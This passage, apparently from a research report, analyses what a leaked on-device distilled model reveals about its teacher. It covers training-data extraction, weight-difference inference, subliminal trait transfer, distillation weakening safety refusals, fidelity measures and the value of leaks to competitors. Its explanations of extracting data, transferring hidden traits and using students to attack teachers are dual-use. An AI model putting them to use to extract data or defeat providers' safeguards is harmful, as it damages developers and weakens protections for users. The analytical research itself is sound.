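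Adapters are similar. Simon found that Apple stopped offering adapters to outside developers in its 2026 operating systems but kept using them itself. Even the version of Core Advanced that other companies' apps can call is the base model plus an adapter. Apple's catalogue lists a draft model for 135 use cases, so an observer could learn a lot about Apple's products from the catalogue but almost nothing about Gemini.

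### The device's own safety system

Simon also found the names of several safety components on the Mac. Two 300-million-parameter models, a safety classifier and an image guard, run in a separate process from Core Advanced. Their names suggest that they screen requests. In the system log, he saw the names of a component that cleans up text, safety settings for the model's answers, and a deny-list that bans certain tokens from those answers.

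The safety models probably reflect Apple's needs more than Gemini's safety policy. They account for 0.7 of the 2.0 GiB that the whole system held in memory after a long request, so Apple had a strong reason to keep them small. Running them separately lets Apple update them without changing the main model. They aren't among the five models that Apple says it built with Google, and their different tokenizer makes soft distillation from a Gemini teacher less likely. Apple could still have trained the classifier on a larger model's judgements, but an observer would struggle to tell those judgements from Apple's own rules.

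When the main model declines a request without help from the filters, the refusal is in its weights and may have been learned from the teacher. A refusal from the classifier belongs to the device's safety system. A deny-list is especially weak evidence about the teacher, because a company might ban a token for legal or commercial reasons that apply to only one product.

### Recovering training examples

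Models can reproduce their post-training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers have published this data. They generated a million samples with the 13-billion-parameter version and compared them with the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model is trained to imitate example answers.

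Very few samples matched a training example almost letter for letter, but many had nearly the same content. In one case, the model reproduced a maths question and its solution but changed four of the five answer options. An ordinary text comparison gave this pair a similarity of 0.70, below the usual 0.9 threshold for memorisation, while a comparison based on meaning gave it 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that ordinary text comparison undercounts the recovered data by at least a factor of ten.

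They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 recovered examples and compared it with a copy that they had fine-tuned on the original data. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Instruction following (IFE) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

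A competitor could use such data. The close matches with published examples are better evidence that the data is genuine than the scores are. A model can learn a lot from another model's writing even if none of it is copied from the training data, and Barbero and colleagues had also filtered the samples with Gemini 2.5, which may have improved them.

Barbero and colleagues also recovered data from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers to questions. This is more surprising because reinforcement learning doesn't directly train the model to predict the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths model built on Qwen2.5, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. During training, the probability it assigned to some questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. In another test, the researchers trained a model on 57,000 original questions, recovered questions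 from it and trained a second model on 57,000 of the recovered questions. The two models did about equally well on four maths benchmarks.

Someone with a leaked device model couldn't check the results in the same way, because neither Apple nor Google has published the post-training data for its closed device models. They would have many plausible examples but wouldn't know which were real.

### Examples that the teacher wrote

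Recovered training examples reveal most about the teacher if the teacher generated the answers. Suppose a developer collected 100,000 requests, used the teacher to answer them and trained the student on the results. Every accurately recovered answer would then be a sample of the teacher's output, with its usual length, layout and caveats.

A collection of such answers could also reveal the teacher's policy. If dozens of them explained how two drugs interact but declined to suggest a dose, the observer could reasonably infer a rule about doses. A single refusal would be much weaker evidence of that rule because it could have many causes.

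The answers may also include parts of the teacher's post-training data. Because models reproduce this data, Barbero and colleagues describe distillation as an indirect way of training on it. But an example can be recovered from the student only if the teacher reproduced it and the student then memorised it, so an observer should expect to find similar types of question more often than exact copies.

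The observer also can't see what instructions the teacher had when it wrote the answers. A developer might have told the teacher to keep every answer short enough for a phone screen, then left that instruction out of the student's training data. The observer could easily mistake the resulting brevity for the teacher's normal style. Developers also edit and filter the answers, as Google did for Gemma 2.

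### Comparing weights from before and after fine-tuning

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, take a different approach, which requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The difference between them shows how the training changed the model. The researchers look for public text that would change it in the same way.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning increased the first by 3 and the second by 1. Training on text A would change them by +2 and +1, and training on text B by −1 and +2. Multiplying the matching changes and adding them up gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 for A and −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1 for B. Text A is therefore a much better match. For a real model, the method looks for a collection C of texts that makes the total as large as possible:

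$$\sum_{x \in C} u(x)\cdot(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

θ stands for all the model's weights, and u(x) is the change that a training step on text x would make to them. Checking every possible collection would take far too long, so the software adds one text at a time. The researchers also need to know which optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) the developer used and roughly how long the training lasted.

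In one experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into four topics. They then used their method to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled them with the fine-tuned model and trained a new model on them. The new model sorted 80% of articles correctly, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The method recovered less on two other classification tasks. On one of them, film reviews, it raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, while training on the real data gave 81%.

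The method finds a substitute for the training data rather than recovering it. When Morris and colleagues used it on a Llama model fine-tuned on web pages, training on the text it chose worked much better than training on random text. But the chosen text was barely more similar to the real data than random text.

A base model with an adapter provides the right kind of pair, as long as the developer kept the base weights fixed while training the adapter, which is the usual practice. The adapter contains two small tables, A and B, and the software adds their product to a table of base weights W₀:

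$$W_{\text{after}} = W_0 + BA$$

So W₀ is the table before the adapter's training and W₀ + BA is the table after it. Google says Chrome downloads such an adapter for its Proofreader feature. But by comparing these two tables, an observer could learn only what kind of text Google used to teach Nano to proofread. They could learn nothing about the main post-training, because it was already complete in the base model. They also wouldn't know which optimiser Google had used.

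The observer would need a copy of the student from before the main post-training to study that stage, and companies have no reason to put one on a device. For Gemini Nano 4, the public Gemma 4 model it started from might serve as a partial substitute, though the difference between the two would include the effects of compressing the weights as well as any new training. Comparing successive versions of Nano in Chrome is less promising because their weights can differ so much.

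### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up a teacher's trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they give a teacher a preference, for example by telling it to love cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a student on the numbers. The student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

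The effect extends to skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. Another copy of the original model got better at counting letters after training on these answers. A leaked student could therefore have traits of its teacher that its developer never noticed in the training text.

How likely this is depends on whether the two models need to start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original explanation by Cloud and colleagues, which suggests that they do. Under certain conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student's weights towards the teacher's if the two models began as copies. For example, a model may contain an accidental link between cats and the number 87. A copy would have the same link, so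 training it on slightly too many 87s could make it favour cats. An unrelated model would probably have different links.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model, whereas the noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the preference.

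But Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. They trained many students on number lists and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal. The last column gives the median increase for those students, in percentage points.

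| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

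These results show that the effect does not require shared starting weights, though it is usually far weaker without them. Most of the models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed such long training that the students' general language ability declined.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number lists. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the gap by proposing that the student learns an internal direction that pushes it towards the trait, and that the parts of this direction that help it predict unrelated text are specific to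 each model.

Soft distillation may pass traits between different models more easily. Tang and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with soft targets, where the students write the text themselves. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, all with compatible tokenizers. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced the effect, so some of the information came from the probabilities of those names, even though the names didn't appear in the text.

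Apple's device models could have picked up more of Gemini's hidden traits if the foundation they share came from Google than if Apple built it alone.

Even a trait that came from the teacher in this way may only approximate the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the output of teachers with known preferences for colours, animals and cities, among other things. In 678 of 900 cases, a different preference increased more in the student than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald. These teachers and students were copies of the same model, so transfer between unrelated models may be even less precise.

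An observer may not need to guess which traits to test for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called weight lens. Using only a student's weights, it identified the hidden trait of nearly every student tested. But identifying one planted preference is much easier than finding an unknown trait in a commercial model that has learned many things.

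### How safety behaviour changes in distillation

A student can pick up its teacher's attitude to harm from correct answers to ordinary questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept more risk of harming people in pursuit of a goal and another to accept less. Both versions answered the same academic questions, including science questions, and the researchers trained separate students on each version's correct answers. They then tested the students on scenarios where a business goal conflicted with people's safety. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 59% of the scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the other. For a student based on Granite, an IBM model, the figures were 52% and 28%.

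The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the Granite students of those teachers hardly differed. They also found no consistent pattern in how often the students refused plainly harmful requests. But the two teachers refused such requests at nearly the same rate, so the experiment can't show whether a difference in refusals would have passed to the students.

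Other experiments suggest that a refusal may not reach the student if the teacher gives it only in rare circumstances. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a particular combination of common words. The teachers refused at least 99% of these requests, while students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3%. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for answers to ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%. So when a student trained only on its teacher's text answers questions about a rare subject, that is weak evidence that the teacher would answer them too.

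A student that learns to refuse may not refuse the same requests as its teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teachers to refuse requests containing the letters "tq" and tested whether the models also refused requests containing similar strings. Each model's score was its refusal rate for "tq" minus its refusal rate for the similar strings, so a perfectly selective model would score 1. When the letters came at the end of the request, three Llama teachers scored between 0.09 and 0.61, but all of their students scored about 0.91. Students trained on the same prompts without a teacher averaged 0.89. The Llama students had therefore learned when to refuse mainly from the 150 training examples with "tq" rather than from their teachers. A smaller Qwen student did depend on its teacher.

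Training on a safe teacher's refusals can make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate set of prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The rate for one student, Gemma-2-2B, rose from 5.0% before distillation to 21.6% afterwards. Anyone using this student to estimate o1-mini's rate would have arrived at about seven times the true figure.

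About a third of o1-mini's responses discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. The researchers suspect these responses weakened the students' safeguards, and removing those responses reduced or reversed the damage.

A student can also become less safe even when its distillation data contains nothing harmful. Budathoki and colleagues distilled Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B using ordinary instructions. On one safety benchmark, the student's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 16% to 51% when both models used their chat template, but only to 19% when neither did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. Their results for Gemma don't clearly support this, since the rate stayed below 20% whenever only one model used the template.

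A developer may notice such problems and fix them before shipping the student. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve a student's truthfulness or ethics without the original distillation data. The repaired student's behaviour in these areas would partly reflect the examples the developer chose for the repair.

Mistakes may be a better clue to the teacher than good behaviour. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, especially when the student relies heavily on the teacher. For example, the developer's own safety training could more easily explain a polite refusal than an odd mistake about a particular law.

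Mansurov and colleagues cite evidence that distillation can make attacks on one model more likely to work on another, so knowledge of a student can help someone attack its teacher.

### What stays on the company's servers

At best, a student shows the results of its teacher's post-training. It doesn't contain the other models and documents that the developer used to produce them, or the safeguards that surround the teacher when customers use it. These are the main parts that don't reach the device:

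| Part | What it does | What an observer might learn from the student |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Score the teacher's answers during reinforcement learning | Which kinds of answer probably scored well, but not the scores |
| Written policies and instructions for human raters | Define what counts as a good or acceptable answer | Some of the rules, by comparing many answers |
| Server-side classifiers | Check requests to the teacher and its answers | Almost nothing |
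| The teacher's standing instructions | Set its tone and limits in a particular product | Perhaps some habits, if the developer also used them when generating training text |
| Account monitoring | Looks for customers who misuse the teacher | Nothing |

Server-side classifiers can make a student misleading in the opposite direction from a lost refusal. A developer can turn them off while the teacher writes training text, so the student may learn answers that the teacher's customers would never receive.

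Similarly, someone with the whole device package for Chrome's scam detection could see what Gemini Nano is used to detect on a suspicious page, but not how Safe Browsing then classifies the page.

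## Measuring how closely the student reproduces the teacher's outputs

A student's phrasing, refusals and mistakes are evidence about the teacher only to the extent that the student copied them. Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's. It differs from quality, because a student can answer most questions correctly but get different questions wrong from its teacher, or give one answer a high probability where its teacher spread the probability over several.

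### Top tokens, probabilities and whole answers

The simplest measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of predictions for which both models have the same first choice. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, used it together with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes all the probabilities into account:

$$D(P_T\,\|\,P_S) = \sum_x P_T(x)\,\log\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

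With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical distributions score 0.

Suppose a teacher gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and student A gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both prefer the first token, so they agree perfectly by the first measure. But the divergence is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.6} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} = 0 + 0.33 - 0.11 = 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

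Student B prefers a different token from the teacher, yet its probabilities are closer overall:

| Model | Probabilities | Same first choice as the teacher | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Yes | 0.22 |
| Student B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | No | 0.09 |

Student A better predicts the teacher's most likely answer, while student B better predicts how often the teacher would give each answer.

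The two measures can also rank real students differently. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), a student trained by ordinary fine-tuning agreed with the teacher's first choice at 94.25% of positions, compared with 93.82% for one trained by on-policy distillation. But the fine-tuned student's probabilities were further from the teacher's. On a symmetric measure related to KL, its divergence was 0.0172, compared with 0.0147 for the distilled student. The untrained student scored 0.0170, so fine-tuning had not brought the probabilities any closer to the teacher's.

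High agreement on single tokens doesn't guarantee similar responses, because a response contains many tokens. If two models had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the others, they would write the same 200-token response only 13% of the time. Many of the differences would be harmless changes of wording, so researchers also compare whole responses. They check whether the final answers match, count shared phrases, or use another model to judge how similar the meanings are.

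A small share of differing outputs can account for most of the gap in ability between two models. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 4-billion-parameter teacher before any distillation between them. The models' first choices differed at only 13.93% of positions in the small model's writing, but the small model solved 28.4% of a set of maths problems and the teacher solved 76.9%. When the researchers substituted the teacher's choice at about 90% of the disagreements, the small model's score rose to 74.5%.

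An agreement score also needs a baseline, because two good models will often agree even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of questions, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, even though the second didn't copy the third. The researchers therefore compared each student with another that had learned in the same way from a different teacher.

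### Good students that are poor copies

Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The teacher combined the predictions of five networks, and the best student agreed with it on about 86% of new photographs. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much.

The students' limited size wasn't the main reason they differed from their teachers. Even when a single network taught another of the same size and design, so that a perfect copy was possible, the two agreed on fewer than 80% of new photographs. In a simpler version of the experiment, the student didn't fully match the teacher even on the photographs used for distillation. They agreed on 79% of these after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

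The researchers got an almost perfect copy when they started the student from a blend of random weights and at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, but 25% wasn't enough. This suggests that a device model made by shrinking its teacher could be a much better copy than one that started from other weights, although the researchers didn't shrink a network in this experiment.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether better language-model students match their teachers more closely. They distilled Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smallest Qwen student's maths results by about 10%. But across six maths tests, the rank correlation between a student's score and its agreement with the teacher's final answers ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. Two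 of these correlations were statistically significant, so on those tests the better students agreed with their teachers less. The correlation between a student's score and the similarity of its written reasoning to the teacher's was weak, between −0.25 and 0.01.

An observer therefore can't use a leaked student's benchmark scores to judge how well it copies its teacher. High agreement can also be misleading, because any two models that can do arithmetic will agree on most simple arithmetic problems. Some small students gave the same final answers as their teacher on up to 94.5% of such problems.

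*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) found a closer link between fidelity and performance when the student had less data than its teacher. Distillation raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over training on the correct labels when the student had a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, but by only 2 points when it had all of it. The students that gained most also tended to agree most with their teachers, though none agreed completely. Device models often train on less data than larger models, so copying may explain more of their quality than Stanton and colleagues' results suggest. But this evidence comes mainly from image classifiers that learned from teachers of their own size.

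A student can also misrepresent how certain its teacher is. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled GPT-2 into smaller models on biomedical questions, using one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's because the training data left out the teacher's other possible answers. In a second experiment, where every student had the same starting weights and training answers, the students' answers varied about as much as the teacher's.

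A student whose answers vary as much as the teacher's overall may still vary on different questions. Cui and Pei compared the teacher's variability with the students' and found an R² (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for) of only 0.07. Training on five sampled answers per question raised it to 0.14.

The developer's choice of loss also affects how confident the student is. Some developers minimise the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula. This penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability, but it can make the student overconfident about one of several good options. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a modified loss that increased the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of a Qwen3 student's output by 5% to 29%. An observer who doesn't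 know which loss the developer used can't tell how much of the student's confidence came from its teacher.

### Truncated teacher targets

A developer can save a lot of storage by keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens. One dataset that NVIDIA used has 906 million positions, and storing two bytes at each position for every one of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary would take about 275 terabytes. NVIDIA's researchers stored only the 15 most likely tokens at each position, or 0.01% of the vocabulary, which took 116 gigabytes.

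*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* reports the effect of this truncation on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 knowledge and reasoning questions, students trained on the truncated targets averaged 47.7%, and those trained on the full vocabulary averaged 47.4%. Truncation did not visibly reduce accuracy, but it increased the KL divergence from the teacher's full distribution.

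The reason is that the truncated loss rescales both models' probabilities so that the 15 tokens add up to one, and then compares only those. The full divergence has three parts:

$$D(P_T\,\|\,P_S) = M\,D_{\text{kept}} + (1-M)\,D_{\text{rest}} + D_{\text{split}}$$

M is the total probability the teacher gives to the kept tokens. D_kept compares the student's and teacher's relative probabilities within that set, and D_rest does the same for the other tokens. D_split compares how each model divides its probability between the two sets. The truncated loss contains only D_kept.

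Suppose the developer keeps the earlier teacher's first two tokens, which have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. A student that gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has the same two-to-one ratio between the first two, so its training loss is zero. But it gives the third token 0.25 where the teacher gives it 0.1, and the full divergence is 0.07 nats. The benchmark wouldn't detect this difference, because NVIDIA had the students always output their most likely token, which is still the first one.

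The same approach worked with a larger Qwen3 pair, but not with NVIDIA's own Nemotron models. The Nemotron students did well with 0.1% of the vocabulary, but with 0.02% or less they failed to write the marker that ends their reasoning. For the Qwen3 models, the researchers had added the reasoning markers to the kept tokens by hand.

Truncation looks worse in studies that measure the probabilities themselves. In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), students trained on fewer than 25 tokens per position predicted text less well than students trained without a teacher. It took about 300 tokens to come close to full distillation. The students were also badly calibrated, although their teacher was almost perfectly calibrated. (A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives a token a probability of 70%.)

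The probability that a leaked student assigns to an unlikely token may therefore have come from the student's own earlier training. The file doesn't directly show whether the developer truncated the targets.

### Changes between distillation and shipping

Capacity limits how much of the teacher a student can copy, and phone models are small. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* includes an experiment with tiny language models that predict Shakespeare one character at a time. The table shows how often each model's first choice differed from the teacher's:

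| Student | Trained without the teacher | Trained mainly on the teacher's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same width as the teacher | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Half the teacher's width | 25.2% | 21.4% |

Distillation removed about a quarter of the disagreement for the full-width student and 15% for the narrower one. The gap between a frontier model and a phone model is far larger, and the optimisation problem that Stanton and colleagues described is a further obstacle. According to the distillation scaling law, a better teacher doesn't necessarily help.

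Most device models then go through quantisation, which rounds their weights to save memory. A 2-bit weight can take only four values. The rounding errors slightly change the score of every token, which matters most when the top tokens have similar probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 have scores only 0.05 apart, so a small error can reverse their order. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the scores are 2.9 apart and the order usually stays the same. But a long answer can contain many close choices, and a different token early on can change all the text that follows.

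The developer may also fine-tune the student without the teacher, for example to shorten its answers or change how it handles sensitive requests. This is one reason the two models' safety behaviour can differ. If the fine-tuning is stored in a separate adapter, an observer can remove it, but they can't easily undo training that changed the base weights.

Differences caused by prompts are easier to control. If the prompt on a phone limits the student to one-sentence answers, and the teacher answers its customers under different instructions, a comparison of the two products partly measures the effect of those instructions. An observer can give the student any prompt, but may not be able to remove the provider's hidden instructions to the teacher.

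### When the student is a useful proxy

The student is most reliable on common text, where both models usually assign most of their probability to the same few tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tokens among both models' top candidates accounted for 97% to 99% of each model's total probability. But most competent models predict common text well, so a match there reveals little about a particular teacher.

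Style is more informative, because a teacher's usual phrases, layouts and ways of hedging recur throughout the distillation data, though later fine-tuning can replace them.

The teacher's typical errors are also useful evidence. In the Shakespeare experiment, distillation increased a full-width student's agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but only about 2 points where it was right. This is probably partly because models trained without a teacher already agree on many correct answers, so agreement has less room to increase. Narrower students copied fewer of the errors. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found a similar pattern in particle physics, where all 30 distilled classifiers repeated more of their teacher's mistakes than the same classifiers did when trained without a teacher.

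A particular mistake may still be the student's own, so an observer should compare unrelated models here too.

Rare knowledge is harder to copy. Li and colleagues tracked the disagreements between their two Qwen3 models during on-policy distillation. By the end, the student matched the teacher's choice in 35.5% of the original disagreements, but new disagreements had appeared, equal to 12.9% of the original number. Where the teacher's choice was outside the student's 16 most likely tokens, the student matched it only 14.6% of the time. The loss covered only those 16 tokens, so it never directly trained the student toward that choice. A student's failure to produce an obscure fact is therefore very weak evidence that its teacher can't produce it either.

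Hard reasoning has a similar problem, because one wrong step can ruin a long solution. If the student fails a difficult maths problem, that is almost no evidence about whether the teacher would solve it. A success is better evidence that the teacher would solve the problem, but the teacher can still fail.

The student is also a poor guide to the teacher's exact probabilities. If the student gives an answer a probability of 70%, the teacher might give the same answer 40% or 95%. Truncated targets, the choice of loss, quantisation and later fine-tuning can all change the student's probabilities, and they don't all change them in the same direction.

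### Checking the student against the teacher's API

If the teacher is still available, an observer can query it directly, but will usually get only text or the probabilities of the top few tokens. The teacher API in *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026), for example, returned probabilities for 32 tokens per position.

An observer can estimate a hidden probability by asking the teacher the same question repeatedly, as long as the provider allows sampling from the teacher's unmodified distribution. For a token with a probability of 30%, about 900 samples give an estimate within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. This is practical for one important question but not for every position in a large collection of text. The student gives its full distribution immediately, but its probabilities may differ from the teacher's by much more than 3 points.

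Text alone also isn't enough to measure the KL divergence. The observer can collect answers from the teacher and calculate the average negative log probability the student assigns to them, but this is the sum of the divergence and the teacher's own uncertainty. For the first teacher and student A, the average would be 1.12 nats, of which 0.90 is the teacher's uncertainty and 0.22 is the divergence. The observer would see only the total, so they could conclude only that the divergence was at most 1.12 nats. If the API returned the teacher's top few probabilities, they could treat all the other tokens as one group and calculate a minimum too.

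Agreement on whole answers is much easier to measure. An observer could give the student and teacher the same 400 questions, of the kind they care about, and compare the final answers. If the models agreed on 80%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The observer should also test an unrelated model of similar quality. If that model agreed with the teacher on 76% of the questions, most of the student's agreement would reflect general competence rather than copying.

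A close match between student and teacher would justify using the student for a large private search on similar questions, and the observer could then test the most interesting findings on the teacher. It wouldn't justify trusting the student on other subjects, since fidelity can be high for everyday advice and low for tax law. An observer without access to the teacher can make this comparison only if someone has saved enough of the teacher's answers.

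## Judging what the information is worth to competitors and states

The value of a leaked finding about the teacher depends on who would act on it and how else they could have got it. Even a new, well-supported finding can be useless. A rival that learned how many layers a Gemini model has, for example, would probably not change its plans for its next model.

### Four questions

Four questions give a rough estimate of what a disclosed fact is worth:

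1. Is it already public?
2. Could the recipient learn it from the teacher's API, and at what cost?
3. Would it change what the recipient does?
4. How soon will it go out of date?

A fact is worth no more to a recipient than the cost of the cheapest other way to learn it. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues measured the width of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200, so a leak of that number would have saved a competitor at most $200. After OpenAI changed its API, a leak could have saved more. But a leak saves nothing if the competitor would never have paid for the number, and it wouldn't have paid unless the number could change a decision.

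Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use similar criteria in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They define algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, and ask whether outsiders can detect an insight, how easily it transfers to other models, and how long it will stay valuable. They don't estimate the damage from losing any particular insight, but they note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

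They also cite an estimate that helps with the fourth question. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power (compute) needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A technique that makes training g times as efficient is therefore equivalent to

$$t = 8\log_2 g \ \text{months}$$

of average progress. Doubling efficiency is worth eight months, and a 25% improvement is worth about two and a half. A student may reach customers months after its teacher finished training, so by the time anyone analyses it, the rest of the field may have made up for a small improvement by other means. The secret would still have some value if nobody had rediscovered it, because a competitor could add it to whatever else the field had found.

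The table applies the four questions to each kind of information. The last two columns are judgements.

| Information | Already public? | Available through the teacher's API? | Would it change a decision? | How soon does it go stale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Often, as with Gemma 4 | Token counts can confirm a known tokenizer cheaply, but not reveal an unknown one in full | Seldom, though it can help to identify and date the teacher | Over several years |
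| Architecture | Basic layer design often, size rarely | Width was, for up to $1,000, until providers restricted the method | Seldom, because the student doesn't show the teacher's size | In about one model generation |
| Training data | Only in outline | A few memorised passages | Possibly for a rival, often for a litigant | In a year or two for a rival, hardly at all for a litigant |
| Post-training recipe | General methods, but few details | The resulting behaviour is, but not the examples or rules behind it | More often, if the teacher wrote the student's training examples | Within months |
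| Output distribution | No | Text is, but full probabilities usually aren't | Seldom, if the recipient can query the teacher | When the company replaces the teacher |

For a competitor, the post-training recipe is the most promising row. Even there, much of what an observer can recover describes the student.

### Other routes to the same knowledge

Open models and technical reports are the cheapest alternative. They give a competitor exact dimensions, often with the developers' reasons for choosing them, and reading them carries no legal risk. Developers have published some of the most valuable ideas in the field. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for making models more helpful by training them on people's preferences. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.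 But companies publish much less about their closed models than they used to, so a competitor can't count on the next such idea appearing in a paper.

People who have worked on a teacher know much more about it than its student can reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 security and AI experts, who considered human sources the most serious threat to algorithmic insights. Some important insights are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. A former employee can also explain which approaches failed, while the student contains only the choices that the team kept. Most people who change jobs break no law, but one former Google engineer was convicted of economic espionage and of stealing confidential AI technology for China's benefit (Axios report, reposted by Currier, 2026).

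Stealing the teacher's weights would answer most questions about its architecture and behaviour, and the thief could also run the model. This theft should be far harder than copying a student from a laptop. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five levels of protection. The second-lowest already requires a developer to keep weights on servers and off local devices, which is impossible for a model that runs on customers' phones. The highest is meant to withstand operations by about 1,000 specialists with a budget of up to $1 billion. Copying a student is therefore one of the easiest ways to get information about its teacher, though that information is among the least complete.

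### The 2026 distillation accusations

Competitors can also collect the teacher's outputs on a large scale through its API. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. If an average exchange cost five cents, which is only a guess, the total would have been about $800,000.

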